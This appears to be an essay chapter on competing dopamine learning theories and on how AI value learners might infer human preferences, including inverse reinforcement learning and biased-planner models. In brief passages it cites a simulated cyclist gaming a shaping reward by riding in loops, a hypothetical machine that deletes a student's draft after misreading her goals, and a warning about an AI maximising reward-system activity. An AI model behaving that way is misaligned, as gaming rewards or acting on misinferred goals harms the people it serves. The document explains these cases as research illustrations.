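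Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned away from the side of the brain with the recording fibre. The size of the rise did not change when the mouse got more or less water than it expected. The rise shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice made the same turn. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation.

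The habit formula from the previous section, H ← H + α(1 − H), contains this quantity and has no term for reward. The error is the part in brackets, which is the gap between an action that has just happened (1) and how strongly the setting predicted it (H). After ten visits to the coffee shop, H is 0.40 and the error is 0.60. After sixty visits, the error is down to 0.05.

The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the mice chose. Over a session, the mice became biased towards the choice paired with stimulation, at both a lower laser power (ten mice) and a higher one (seven mice). Stimulating the same region when the outcome arrived had no effect, and the mice neither sought nor avoided a place where they received stimulation. Stimulation during the choice therefore made the mice more likely to repeat it, but they showed no sign of finding the stimulation pleasant.

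A learner that only repeats its past choices can't discover which ones are good, and a simulated one kept choosing at random. When Greenstreet and colleagues combined it with a learner that used reward, the pair learned faster than the reward learner alone. The mice showed a similar shift from relying on reward to relying on repetition. Silencing the tail of the striatum had no effect early in training, but it had a growing effect once the mice chose correctly more than 65% of the time.

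This mechanism could plausibly turn choices into habits, though the evidence that the resulting behaviour would pass the outcome devaluation test for a habit comes from models. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as loud noises and puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in their mice, and suggest that separate groups of cells carry the two signals.

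### Looking back from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes the most radical rival theory, in which animals learn by looking back from important events to what came before them, rather than by correcting forecasts of reward. The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In this model, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning, either because the event matters in itself or because it leads to something that does.

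Suppose someone's phone buzzes 50 times a day and five of the buzzes are messages from a close friend. Looking forward, a buzz is a poor sign of a message from the friend, because only 10% of buzzes bring one. Looking back, every message came with a buzz. ANCCR stores the backward association and uses Bayes' rule to work out the forward one when it is needed:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(cue)

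In this example, the forecast is 1 × 5/50 = 0.1. If the friend stops writing, P(reward) and the forecast both fall to zero, but the backward association stays at 1 because the brain updates it only when the friend writes.

The 2022 paper reports eleven experiments in which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice that had never tasted sugar water received drops of it at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the dopamine response should shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow, and it grew in every mouse. In another experiment, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a cue. The cue still triggered a dopamine response well after the mice had stopped licking, as expected if the backward association survives.

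In a more direct test, mice received two cues in a row before the sugar. In temporal-difference learning, the earlier cue gains its value from the errors at the later one, so the researchers suppressed dopamine from the start of the later cue until the sugar came. Their simulations of temporal-difference learning predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned.

### Extra water with and without warning

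Supporters of forecasting have a strong counterexample. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that water followed odour A 75% of the time. Over five sessions, the dopamine response to the water shrank and the response to the odour grew, much as in Schultz's monkeys. Some mice then got extra water without warning, while others got the same amount but always after a new odour, C.

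In both groups, half of all the water now came without odour A, so the backward association weakened equally and ANCCR predicts similar results. But only the mice that got water without warning licked less when they smelled odour A. Their dopamine response to it also fell sharply, and by more than in the other group.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference because the error at odour A depends on how good things were just before it. Water that may arrive at any moment makes waiting valuable. If an odour always announces the water, waiting is worth less, because even in the best case the water is still a few seconds away. These invented values show the pattern:

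| Phase | Discounted value after odour A | Value of waiting | Error at odour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Extra water without warning | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Extra water after odour C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The explanation depends on how the mice represent the waiting period. A version of the theory that ignores waiting predicts no change in either group, and a version in which mice time the wait perfectly predicts a drop in both. Qian and colleagues got their best results by assuming that, as the wait goes on, mice grow more confident that the next trial is near. The 2022 ANCCR paper had already argued that this sort of freedom in choosing a representation makes temporal-difference theories impossible to refute.

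Qian and colleagues have two good answers. First, their assumption also predicts how the mice behaved after odour B, which meant that no water would come for a while. The mice stopped licking, then gradually started again. Second, the team used the temporal-difference error to train a neural network only on the sequence of odours and water, and the network developed a similar representation although the team had not built it in.

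### Ten times fewer lessons

The standard version of temporal-difference learning also has a problem with learning speed. Under this model, an animal learns the same amount from each pairing of a tone with sugar, however long it waits for the next one. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained some mice with a minute between trials and others with ten minutes.

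The mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation, while the mice with ten-minute gaps needed about nine. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half, so the extra pairings in the faster schedule did not speed up learning. If the mice had learned the same amount from each pairing, those with ten-minute gaps would also have needed about 94, which would have taken more than 15 hours of training. Dopamine responses to the tone showed about the same ratio, appearing after 36 pairings with the short gaps and about four with the long ones.

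The speed of learning depends on the time between rewards, not between tones. When sugar followed only half of the tones, with a minute between trials, mice learned after 45 rewards instead of 94. Neither fewer trials per day nor more time in the apparatus explained the result. ANCCR predicts this pattern because it updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. For the association to reflect the same stretch of past time, each reward has to count for more when rewards are rare.

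Someone who prefers temporal-difference learning could let its learning rate rise with the time between rewards. Burke, Taylor and colleagues tried this and got an approximate fit, but with only about a sixteenth of ANCCR's statistical support. They object that the change is arbitrary because the theory updates forecasts at every moment and doesn't explain why the gap between rewards should matter. The objection is fair, but the theory could still be right about what animals learn even if it is wrong about how fast they learn it. The proportional rule also failed when the gap was an hour, predicting learning after 1.3 pairings when the mice took 3.6.

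The timing of dopamine dips is harder for the standard theory to explain. It predicts that a missing reward should produce a negative error as soon as the tone has value. In mice that got sugar after half of the tones, dopamine began responding to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but it didn't dip at a missing reward until after about 107. Burke, Taylor and colleagues accept that a modified theory, in which animals learn when to expect a reward only after learning that it is coming, might explain this.

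### Erasing an association

The theories also differ on how animals unlearn. If a cue keeps appearing without its reward, animals stop responding to it, but they relearn very quickly when the reward returns. Many forecasting theories explain this by proposing that the animal infers it is in a new situation, where the cue doesn't predict reward, and keeps its memory of the old one. In ANCCR, the backward association never changed, because it weakens only when the reward arrives without the cue.

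Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this with two tones, A and B, that were each followed by sugar half the time. One group of mice then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but in between they heard tone B and still sometimes got sugar after it. The researchers later stopped all the sugar, then brought it back for both tones. The first group started licking in response to tone A again within a few trials. The second group relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it.

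Dopamine was necessary for this loss. When the researchers used a laser to suppress dopamine cells for five seconds after each delivery of sugar following tone B, the mice later relearned tone A quickly. One theory of inferred situations could explain the results without the laser but not the result with it, although according to the paper this might be due to details of the model. The laser also pushed dopamine below its normal level, so it did more than remove a burst.

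A further experiment avoids that complication. Mice heard tone A without sugar for five days before starting sessions in which tone B led to sugar. If they had already come to associate tone A with a new situation, later sugar after tone B shouldn't have affected it. They still relearned tone A more slowly than tone B. Sugar without any tone slowed the relearning of both, which counts against the explanation that the mice had learned to treat A as the bad tone. Earlier work with pigeons found no such lasting effect, so the result needs repeating in other laboratories.

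Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues also suggest, in reply to Qian's team, that mice treat odours A and C as much the same. If so, when an odour signals every delivery of water, every reward still follows an odour, which protects the response to odour A for a while. This is plausible, since even Qian's neural network handled the two odours almost identically, but the idea was added to fit the data, just as the representation of waiting was. The best current evidence on unlearning and learning speed favours ANCCR, while the experiment with extra water still fits forecasting more naturally.

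The difference matters for old attachments like the one between the two men from the night shift. The earlier estimate assumed that each Thursday without a lift removed a fifth of the value left from the lifts. If ANCCR applies to people, the memory that lifts came from this friend would persist until lifts started coming from someone else. But the expectation of a lift would have gone long ago, because the lifts stopped. So the memory might survive for decades without being the reason the men still meet.

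### What an observer could read from a burst

Imagine an observer who can watch a person's dopamine as closely as researchers watch a mouse's. The smoker who has decided to stop notices a packet on the table, and the observer sees a burst. Its meaning depends on which account is right, and perhaps on where in the brain it occurs:

| Account | What the burst would show |
|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | The smoker's forecast of reward has just risen |
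| Motivational pull | The urge to smoke has just become stronger |
| ANCCR | The smoker's brain links packets to a later reward and treats them as worth explaining |
| Action prediction error | The smoker has just moved in a way the setting didn't predict |

Someone who smokes happily and has no wish to stop could produce the same burst for any of these reasons. The two people differ in whether they have decided to stop, and the signal doesn't show that.

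Prediction errors are especially misleading about things a person values and can rely on. Suppose a man fully expects to spend the evening with a friend, which is worth 10 to him. When the friend turns up, the error is 10 − 10 = 0. If a stranger then unexpectedly offers him a biscuit worth 1, the error is 1 − 0 = 1. An observer who ranked things by the size of the dopamine burst would rank the biscuit above the evening with the friend. The observer would learn more from an evening when the friend failed to appear, because the error would then be 0 − 10 = −10.

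An observer could estimate the value function by adding up prediction errors over a long period, much as the simulated learner did with the two gambles. But the estimate would be a forecast of reward and, like any cached value, could be out of date. Faults in the signal, such as the distortion that a dopamine drug may cause in the man with Parkinson's disease, would also make the estimate less accurate.

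Causal beliefs don't reveal values either. Knowing that packets lead to nicotine is useful both to a person who wants nicotine and to one who wants to avoid it. In the ANCCR model, punishments as well as rewards are worth explaining, and Burke, Taylor and colleagues found the same relation between spacing and learning when a cue came before a shock. An action error reveals even less about values. It would be close to zero each time the commuter walked into his usual coffee shop, whether he craved coffee or no longer liked it.

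### Brain data and true interests

Some economists hope to use brain data to judge what is good for people. Standard welfare economics treats people as better off when they get what they consistently choose. Since people often choose inconsistently, behavioural economists try to separate choices that reflect a person's true interests from choices that are mistakes. Brain data from the moment of choice might seem to offer an objective way to tell the two apart.

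Zhu (2025) argues in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?* that neural data alone can't inform judgements about welfare. Researchers first need a model of what a brain signal measures, such as a prediction error or a value. They then need a separate standard for which of the things being measured make the person better off. That standard may be long-run preferences, pleasure or something else, but someone has to choose and defend it.

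Zhu counts a signal as useful only if it fits one model better than its rivals, and considers the match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error good enough for simple conditioning tasks. That now looks optimistic, because a rival model, ANCCR, reproduces many of the same classic recordings. By Zhu's condition, those recordings don't settle what dopamine measures.

Even a correct reading of the signal may not settle whether a choice is good for the person. Perhaps seeing the packet briefly distorts the smoker's view of what a cigarette is worth. Or perhaps the smoker is under stress, and a cigarette really is worth more at that moment because it brings relief. Both explanations could predict exactly the same brain activity and the same purchase, but the purchase is a mistake only if the first is true.

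Zhu illustrates the need for a standard with a model in which a choice depends on a weighted average of long-run and short-run utility:

U = λ × (long-run utility) + (1 − λ) × (short-run utility)

Suppose a cigarette has a long-run utility of −4 and a short-run utility of 6. When λ, the weight on long-run utility, is 0.7, the cigarette's overall utility is −2.8 + 1.8 = −1, and the smoker refuses it. If the sight of the packet lowers λ to 0.4, the overall utility rises to −1.6 + 3.6 = 2, and the smoker smokes it. A very good brain scan might detect that λ had fallen, but it couldn't show that the long-run utility is the one that counts. Few people would call it a mistake for a woman to abandon a savings plan to fly to a sick friend, though she too may have let a strong feeling outweigh a long-run goal.

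Brain data can still be useful once there is a standard. If the smoker has asked for help to stop, evidence that seeing cigarette packets triggers the urge to smoke would support treating the next purchase as a lapse and keeping packets out of sight. Without a standard, activity in the brain's reward system is easy to mistake for welfare. Zhu warns that an AI system built to maximise activity in the striatum could push people towards things that are immediately rewarding but bad for them in the long run.

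## What a value learner infers from a person with acquired values

A value learner will seldom have dopamine recordings, so it will mostly have to infer people's values from what they do. A small invented example shows how uncertain those values remain.

An office has a bell at the end of a long corridor, and for years the kitchen has sent out a coffee whenever someone rings it. One clerk walks down the corridor to ring it nearly every morning. A machine that has watched her has to infer what she values.

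### Three explanations for one walk

She may want only the coffee and walk to the bell because she knows that doing so brings coffee. She may want the coffee and also have come to enjoy the bell for its own sake. Or she may want only the coffee but act partly on a cached value of the walk, which would keep her walking for a while even if the coffee stopped.

Suppose the effort of the walk is worth −1 to her and staying at her desk is worth 0. If coffee is worth 4 and the bell nothing, the walk is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If coffee and the bell are worth 2 each, the walk is worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. In the cached-value case, suppose coffee is again worth 4 and she averages a planned and a cached value with equal weights, like the smoker in the earlier example. Both values are 3, so the average is also 3. By the usual choice rule with β at 1, she walks on 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%, of mornings in every case,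 so another ten years of watching would not help the machine distinguish them.

Then the company stops the coffee, and she reads the notice. If coffee was all she wanted, the walk is now worth −1 and she mostly stays at her desk. If she likes the bell, the walk is still worth 2 − 1 = 1. If she has a stale cached value, the planned value drops to −1 but the cached value is still 3, so their average is also 1. The cached value then falls as she makes the walk and gets no coffee. If she corrects a fifth of the error each time, it goes from 3 to 2.2 after one walk and to 1.56 after two.

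| Chance that she walks | Coffee still comes | First morning without coffee | After 5 walks without coffee | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only coffee | 95% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Wants the bell too | 95% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Has a stale cached value | 95% | 73% | 41% | 27% |

Removing the coffee is a form of outcome devaluation test, and it tests whether the clerk wanted only coffee. She is 2.7 times as likely (73/27) to walk on the first morning if she likes the bell or has a stale value as she is if she wanted only coffee. Liking the bell and having a stale value differ only in how her behaviour changes with further experience.

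The difference matters once the machine can act. Suppose that, while the coffee is still on offer, it can have a cup brought to her desk and the bell taken down. If coffee is all she wants, or if she has a stale value, she gets 4 instead of 3 because she no longer has to walk. If she likes the bell, the change leaves her worse off, with 2 instead of 3.

### When the walks tail off

Her walks could become rarer even if she once cared about the bell, because people can unlearn an end as well as a forecast. If the bell became rewarding because it came before coffee, its own reward may fade once the coffee stops. Suppose the reward starts at 2 and loses a fifth each time she rings the bell for nothing. After five walks it is 0.66, which makes the walk worth −0.34. A stale cached value gives the same figure, since by then it has fallen to 0.31 and the average of 0.31 and −1 is −0.34.

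The two explanations also predict the same behavior on all the other mornings. She walks down the corridor equally often whether she is getting over a mistake or losing something she used to enjoy.

Walks that never become less frequent are ambiguous too. If habits depend only on repetition, as in the earlier habit formula and in *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021), each walk strengthens the habit even without coffee. A clerk who still makes the walk years later may love the bell or may just have a strong habit from repeating the walk.

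A better test would leave the bell service running and also offer coffee at her desk. If coffee is all she wants, the desk is worth 4 and the walk 3, so she walks 27% of the time. If she likes the bell, the desk is worth 2 and she walks 73% of the time. If she acts partly on cached values, coffee at the desk has a planned value of 4 but a cached value of 0, because she has never had it there. These average to 2, so she also walks 73% of the time at first, but only 41% after five coffees at her desk and 27% after twenty.

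These are the same percentages as before, but the bell still brings coffee whenever she rings it, so any reward it has acquired shouldn't fade for lack of coffee. If she drifts towards the desk, a stale value is the more likely explanation. The test is less conclusive if the ANCCR theory of dopamine is right, because coffee that arrives without the bell would then weaken the association between them.

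### Rewards that cancel out

A machine can safely ignore some differences between reward functions. Programmers who train software by reinforcement learning often add small rewards for progress. This practice, called shaping, can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

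Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are harmless. The programmer gives every situation a score Φ, called its potential, and pays the learner only for changes in it, as in Dayan's account of pleasure:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a situation with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back costs as much as it earned, apart from discounting. The cyclist would therefore gain nothing by riding in a loop. Over a long sequence of moves the terms cancel in pairs:

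[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The remainder depends only on the starting point, so it changes every plan's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which plan is best.

Suppose the clerk feels a lift worth 2 when she reaches the bell and an equal let-down when she leaves it. Φ in the formula is then 2 at the bell and 0 elsewhere, and we set γ to 1 for simplicity. The trip is worth −1 + 2 + 4 − 2 = 3 with coffee and −1 + 2 − 2 = −1 without it. A clerk who wants only coffee would get the same totals, and the two clerks would also agree on the value of coffee at the desk. The machine does not need to determine whether the lift and the let-down are real, because it would do the same thing for her either way.

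Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best plan in some environment, unless it only rescales the original rewards. A clerk who likes the bell for itself gets 2 for ringing it and doesn't lose that 2 when she leaves. So she should keep walking after the coffee has gone, and the machine does need to know whether she likes the bell or has a stale value.

Stale values are related to shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials already in its stored values. Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections to those values, and under nearly all the usual choice rules they have the same chance of taking each action. A leftover value for standing next to the bell therefore works like a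 reward for arriving there and a penalty for leaving. It can send someone down the corridor for a while, but it doesn't change what is best for her. The proof covers leftover values attached to a situation, whereas the clerk's is attached to a single action, the walk, so the result doesn't strictly apply to her.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

The bell example allowed only three explanations, and the problem is much worse without that restriction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Even if the machine had complete information about what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit, because each can be paired with a planner that produces that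 behaviour.

For the clerk, these explanations all fit as well as any sensible one:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | She does what she does regardless of her values |
| Doing exactly what she does | She takes the most rewarding action at each moment |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | She takes the least rewarding action at each moment |
| The opposite of what she seems to want | She plans carefully to get the worst result |

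Further experiments can't rule these out, since they already match what she would do in any experiment. Whatever the machine does for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible.

When scientists have too many explanations, they usually prefer simple ones, but that doesn't rule out the first three rows of the table, or even the last, which looks complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to generate the clerk's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The programs for the first three rows are hardly longer than that description. The program for the first just lists her behaviour and sets all rewards to zero. The last row needs only the program for the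 sensible explanation and two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner.

A sensible explanation also has to specify her biases, which takes a lot of detail. For instance, people will pay more for something after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need a figure for each such quirk, so a preference for short programs favours the absurd explanations.

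Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would be unreasonable, but they can't say precisely what makes a language reasonable. Their claim that sensible explanations are long is also a conjecture. The minus-sign argument is the hardest to rebut because it applies to any explanation, however short.

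People do manage to guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone. A value learner would need such assumptions too. The same problem arises on a small scale with the extra walks, which could be explained by a liking for the bell in her rewards or by a stale value in her planner.

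### Assuming that people choose well

Most researchers avoid the problem by assuming that people choose nearly as well as they can. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey two fields that arrived at this assumption separately, one in economics and one in machine learning. The assumption can work well. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate what drivers care about in a route, and the quality of its recommendations rose by 16–24%.

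The assumption is roughly right for drivers, who mostly want to arrive soon and without trouble. It is much less accurate for someone like the smoker who has decided to stop.

### A model with two systems

One alternative is to build the conflict into the model. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) combines a fast, automatic system 1 with a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own rewards. In its main example, a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1. The smoothie gives system 1 a reward of 0 and system 2 a reward of 1. Overriding system 1 carries an effort penalty of ψ (psi) for each unit of reward that system 1 misses out on.

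The donut is therefore worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person takes the smoothie only if ψ is 2 or less. Choosing the smoothie a day ahead is easier because system 1 discounts the future more steeply than system 2. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone whose ψ is 3 will eat a donut now but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

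The paper then simulated people of this kind on a grid with a donut and a smoothie in different places. When they started far from the donut, they took a detour to avoid it, but when they started next to it, they ate it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred that they wanted donuts, even with 50 trips from every starting square and the correct discount factors. The two-system method correctly inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

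The method was less reliable when the details of its model were wrong. The paper has two versions of system 1, one that takes into account how the person will actually behave later and one that doesn't. When the method used the version without foresight for people who had foresight, it gave the same wrong answer as the standard method. The opposite mistake did less harm, because the method still got the order of preferences right.

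The detours are useful evidence, because people rarely go out of their way to avoid something they are glad to find. If the clerk asked for a desk in another corridor so that she wouldn't be tempted to ring the bell, we would have some reason to think that she didn't value ringing it. But the paper assumes that system 2's rewards are the person's true ones, which is the kind of standard that Zhu says someone has to choose and defend. If only system 1 enjoyed the bell, the method would ignore that enjoyment. Both systems also have fixed rewards and don't learn, so the model can't represent a cached value that fades with experience.

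### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the lateness to a bias toward immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

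Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to work out the planner from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this can't succeed without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the machine already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational, and they tried both versions.

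They tested the method on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around small mazes. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also chose with some randomness. The score is the reward a machine earned by acting on the goals it had inferred, as a percentage of the most it could have earned:

| How the network modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
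| Assumed the usual noisy choice rule | 80% |
| Learned the planner, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 3% |

The version in the last row illustrates the impossibility result, because it predicted behaviour best while inferring almost nothing useful about goals. When the walls of the maze moved, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a machine has correctly inferred what someone wants.

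Shah and colleagues were cautious about the better scores too, because neural networks plan imprecisely. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98% and the learned planner scored 87%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the bias. But their full results favor learning more than this conclusion suggests. When the person followed the usual noisy choice rule, the exact program, which assumed perfect planning, scored 9% and the learned planner scored 91%.

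The assumptions are harder to defend for acquired values. The clerk's value for one bell can be stale when her other values aren't, so she may not plan the same way across tasks. Knowing her goals in some tasks would help only if those goals were certain, and goals based on learned values often aren't.

### When a known bias helps

A bias can also be informative if the machine knows about it. Suppose two clerks want only coffee, which is worth 4 to one and 2 to the other. If both plan perfectly, they react identically when the coffee stops, because the walk to get it is then worth −1 to each. If both act partly on cached values, the first averages −1 and 3 to get 1 and still walks 73% of the time, while the second averages −1 and 1 to get 0 and walks 50% of the time. The machine can use these rates to infer how much each clerk used to like coffee.

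*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found the same effect in simulations. It tested eight kinds of departure from perfect planning in small random environments. For every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses, a correctly informed observer could learn more about the person's goals than from perfect planning, at least at some strength of the departure. In a driving simulation, the observer began by assigning 25% probability to each of four possible sets of preferences. When the driver looked three steps ahead, the probability assigned to the right set rose to roughly 50%. When the driver looked seven steps ahead, it stayed at about 25%, because drivers who planned that far ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted.

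The benefit depends on having the right model. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as just noisy, its inferences could be worse than its original guess. But getting the type of bias right was often enough, even when the observer had its strength wrong. For the clerk, it might be enough to know that she acts partly on cached values, without knowing her exact learning rate. Chan and colleagues simulated all these people because researchers have no independent record of what a real person wants to check inferences against.

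How close a model has to be is the subject of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that in the worst case even a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred rewards. But that proof uses a person whose oddities occur at exactly the actions the machine happened to observe. Under a smoothness condition, they prove something more encouraging:

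expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive number that measures how sharply the person's choices depend on their rewards. If c is 0.5, reducing the model's error by 0.01 lowers the limit on the squared error by 0.04. The condition roughly requires that making something more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. In a further test, people played a game about landing a spacecraft, and small errors in the model again did little damage.

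This is a good reason to keep improving models of human choice, but it doesn't help with the bell, because the proof assumes that only one set of rewards fits the data best. While the coffee keeps coming, a clerk who likes the bell and one who doesn't behave identically, so a machine could predict both perfectly and still be wrong about whether one of them likes the bell.

### People who are still learning

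A clerk whose learned value for the walk is out of date has to relearn it, and how her behaviour changes as she does so is evidence of her preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions, each equally likely to bring an apple or a banana. Someone who knows these odds has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. But someone who doesn't know the odds may get an apple and repeat the action, which suggests that they like apples.

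Giles and Chan also simulated people whose rewards differed only by shaping terms. An observer could not tell from settled behaviour which rewards a person had, but became almost certain after watching a fairly consistent chooser learn. This observer knew that the learner's estimates had all started at zero. But real people start with values left over from a lifetime of earlier learning, and by Wiewiora's result these can look exactly like shaping rewards.

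In a maze with 25 possible sets of rewards, an observer who assumed the learner had finished learning gave the right set a 4% chance at the start and barely more after watching 181 attempts. An observer who allowed for learning but had some details wrong did much better. For one type of learner, this observer gave the right set at least a 20% chance in most of the settings tested.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner, someone whose average loss from not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer who always guesses that the learner's best option is the one they chose last has a total loss at most 1 more than the learner's own.

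The observer can't learn how much the person values anything else, though. Suppose someone orders coffee every day. He may value tea as much as coffee, or not at all. Ordering coffee is no mistake in either case, so his orders don't reveal which is true, and the observer's total error about his rewards can grow in proportion to the number of days. This limits a machine that may later have to choose for him when coffee isn't available.

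The second kind of learner follows the usual noisy choice rule, and their estimates approach the truth over time. They sometimes choose the worse option, and how often they do shows how much worse it is, as in the earlier example of tea and coffee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if such a person learns reasonably fast, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weak for options the person rarely takes, and it requires the observer to know β. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that the observer can also learn to predict the full pattern of the person's choices.

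The clerk with a stale value fits this second description. On the first morning without coffee she overestimates the walk by 2, and the error shrinks by a fifth with every walk, so her errors add up to no more than 10. An observer using this method would eventually conclude, correctly, that the walk is worth −1 to her. The observer would reach the same figure for a second clerk who used to love the bell and gradually stopped. That figure would be right about what the second clerk wants now, but the observer would miss that she had lost something, because the method assumes that a person's true rewards never change.

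### What else a machine could look at

The machine could run an experiment that changes how she chooses. Studies of habits under time pressure suggest that people rely more on planning when they have time to think. Suppose that on the first morning without coffee a colleague asks the clerk to pause before getting up, and this raises the weight on her planned value from a half to three-quarters. If her cached value is stale, the walk is worth 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the chance that she walks falls from 73% to 50%. If she likes the bell, pausing makes no difference. This would separate the two explanations in a single morning, provided that a pause does shift people towards planning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states more generally that a machine that can choose which tasks to set can identify a person's rewards if the person is fully rational, but that the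 problem is impossible with no assumptions about rationality.

Asking her would be simpler. The same paper points out that telling a machine you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making coffee at eight for several days while it watches. Similarly, the clerk could say in a few seconds that she would miss the bell. But her answer might be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The volunteers who worked for low doses of morphine while calling them placebo were wrong about what was guiding their choices.

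Still, a report is useful because it tends to mislead for different reasons than behaviour does. A stale value could keep the clerk walking, but it wouldn't obviously make her say that she would miss the bell. If she says so and keeps choosing the walk after weeks of coffee at her desk, she very probably values it.

Measurements of her body would add less, because as long as the coffee comes, the bell could set off a burst of dopamine whether she likes the bell itself or only expects coffee. A value learner could learn most from how she reacts to the bell on a morning when she knows there will be no coffee. If she smiles, she probably enjoys the bell. She may still value it even if she doesn't smile, since people visit graves and keep old letters without much pleasure.

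## The case for respecting acquired values

If the machine in the office concludes that the clerk really does like the bell, it still has to decide whether her liking matters. She came to like the bell only because it used to bring coffee, so a designer might tell the machine to get her coffee and ignore the bell.

The argument against a value learner that strips out acquired values has two premises. Adults learned nearly everything they care about from reward, and having learned to value something doesn't make the value any less one's own. Such a learner would therefore discard most of what a person values. Both premises need testing, and so does the conclusion, because the same reasoning seems to imply that a smoker's craving should be respected too.

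### Money as part of happiness

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. But people also desire virtue and money, sometimes without thinking about what these will bring them, so Mill had to explain how people acquire such ends.

Mill answered that people come to desire such things by association. Money has no more natural appeal than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people first want it for what it buys. After long association with everything else they want, they come to want it for itself, and having it makes them happy while lacking it makes them unhappy. It is then part of their happiness, as music or health might be. Mill noticed that the desire to possess money can keep growing while the desire to spend it fades, as it did for the retired bookkeeper.

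He also thought people were lucky to acquire new ends. Without them, he wrote, life "would be a poor thing", because the pleasures we are born able to feel are few and brief. Acquired pleasures can last longer and fill more of a life.

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accused Mill of contradicting himself. If people desire money for itself, pleasure isn't the only thing they desire, and Mill's argument that only pleasure is desirable fails. Moore seems right, since money isn't a feeling. But his objection applies only to Mill's hedonism, and someone who rejects hedonism can still hold that acquired ends count.

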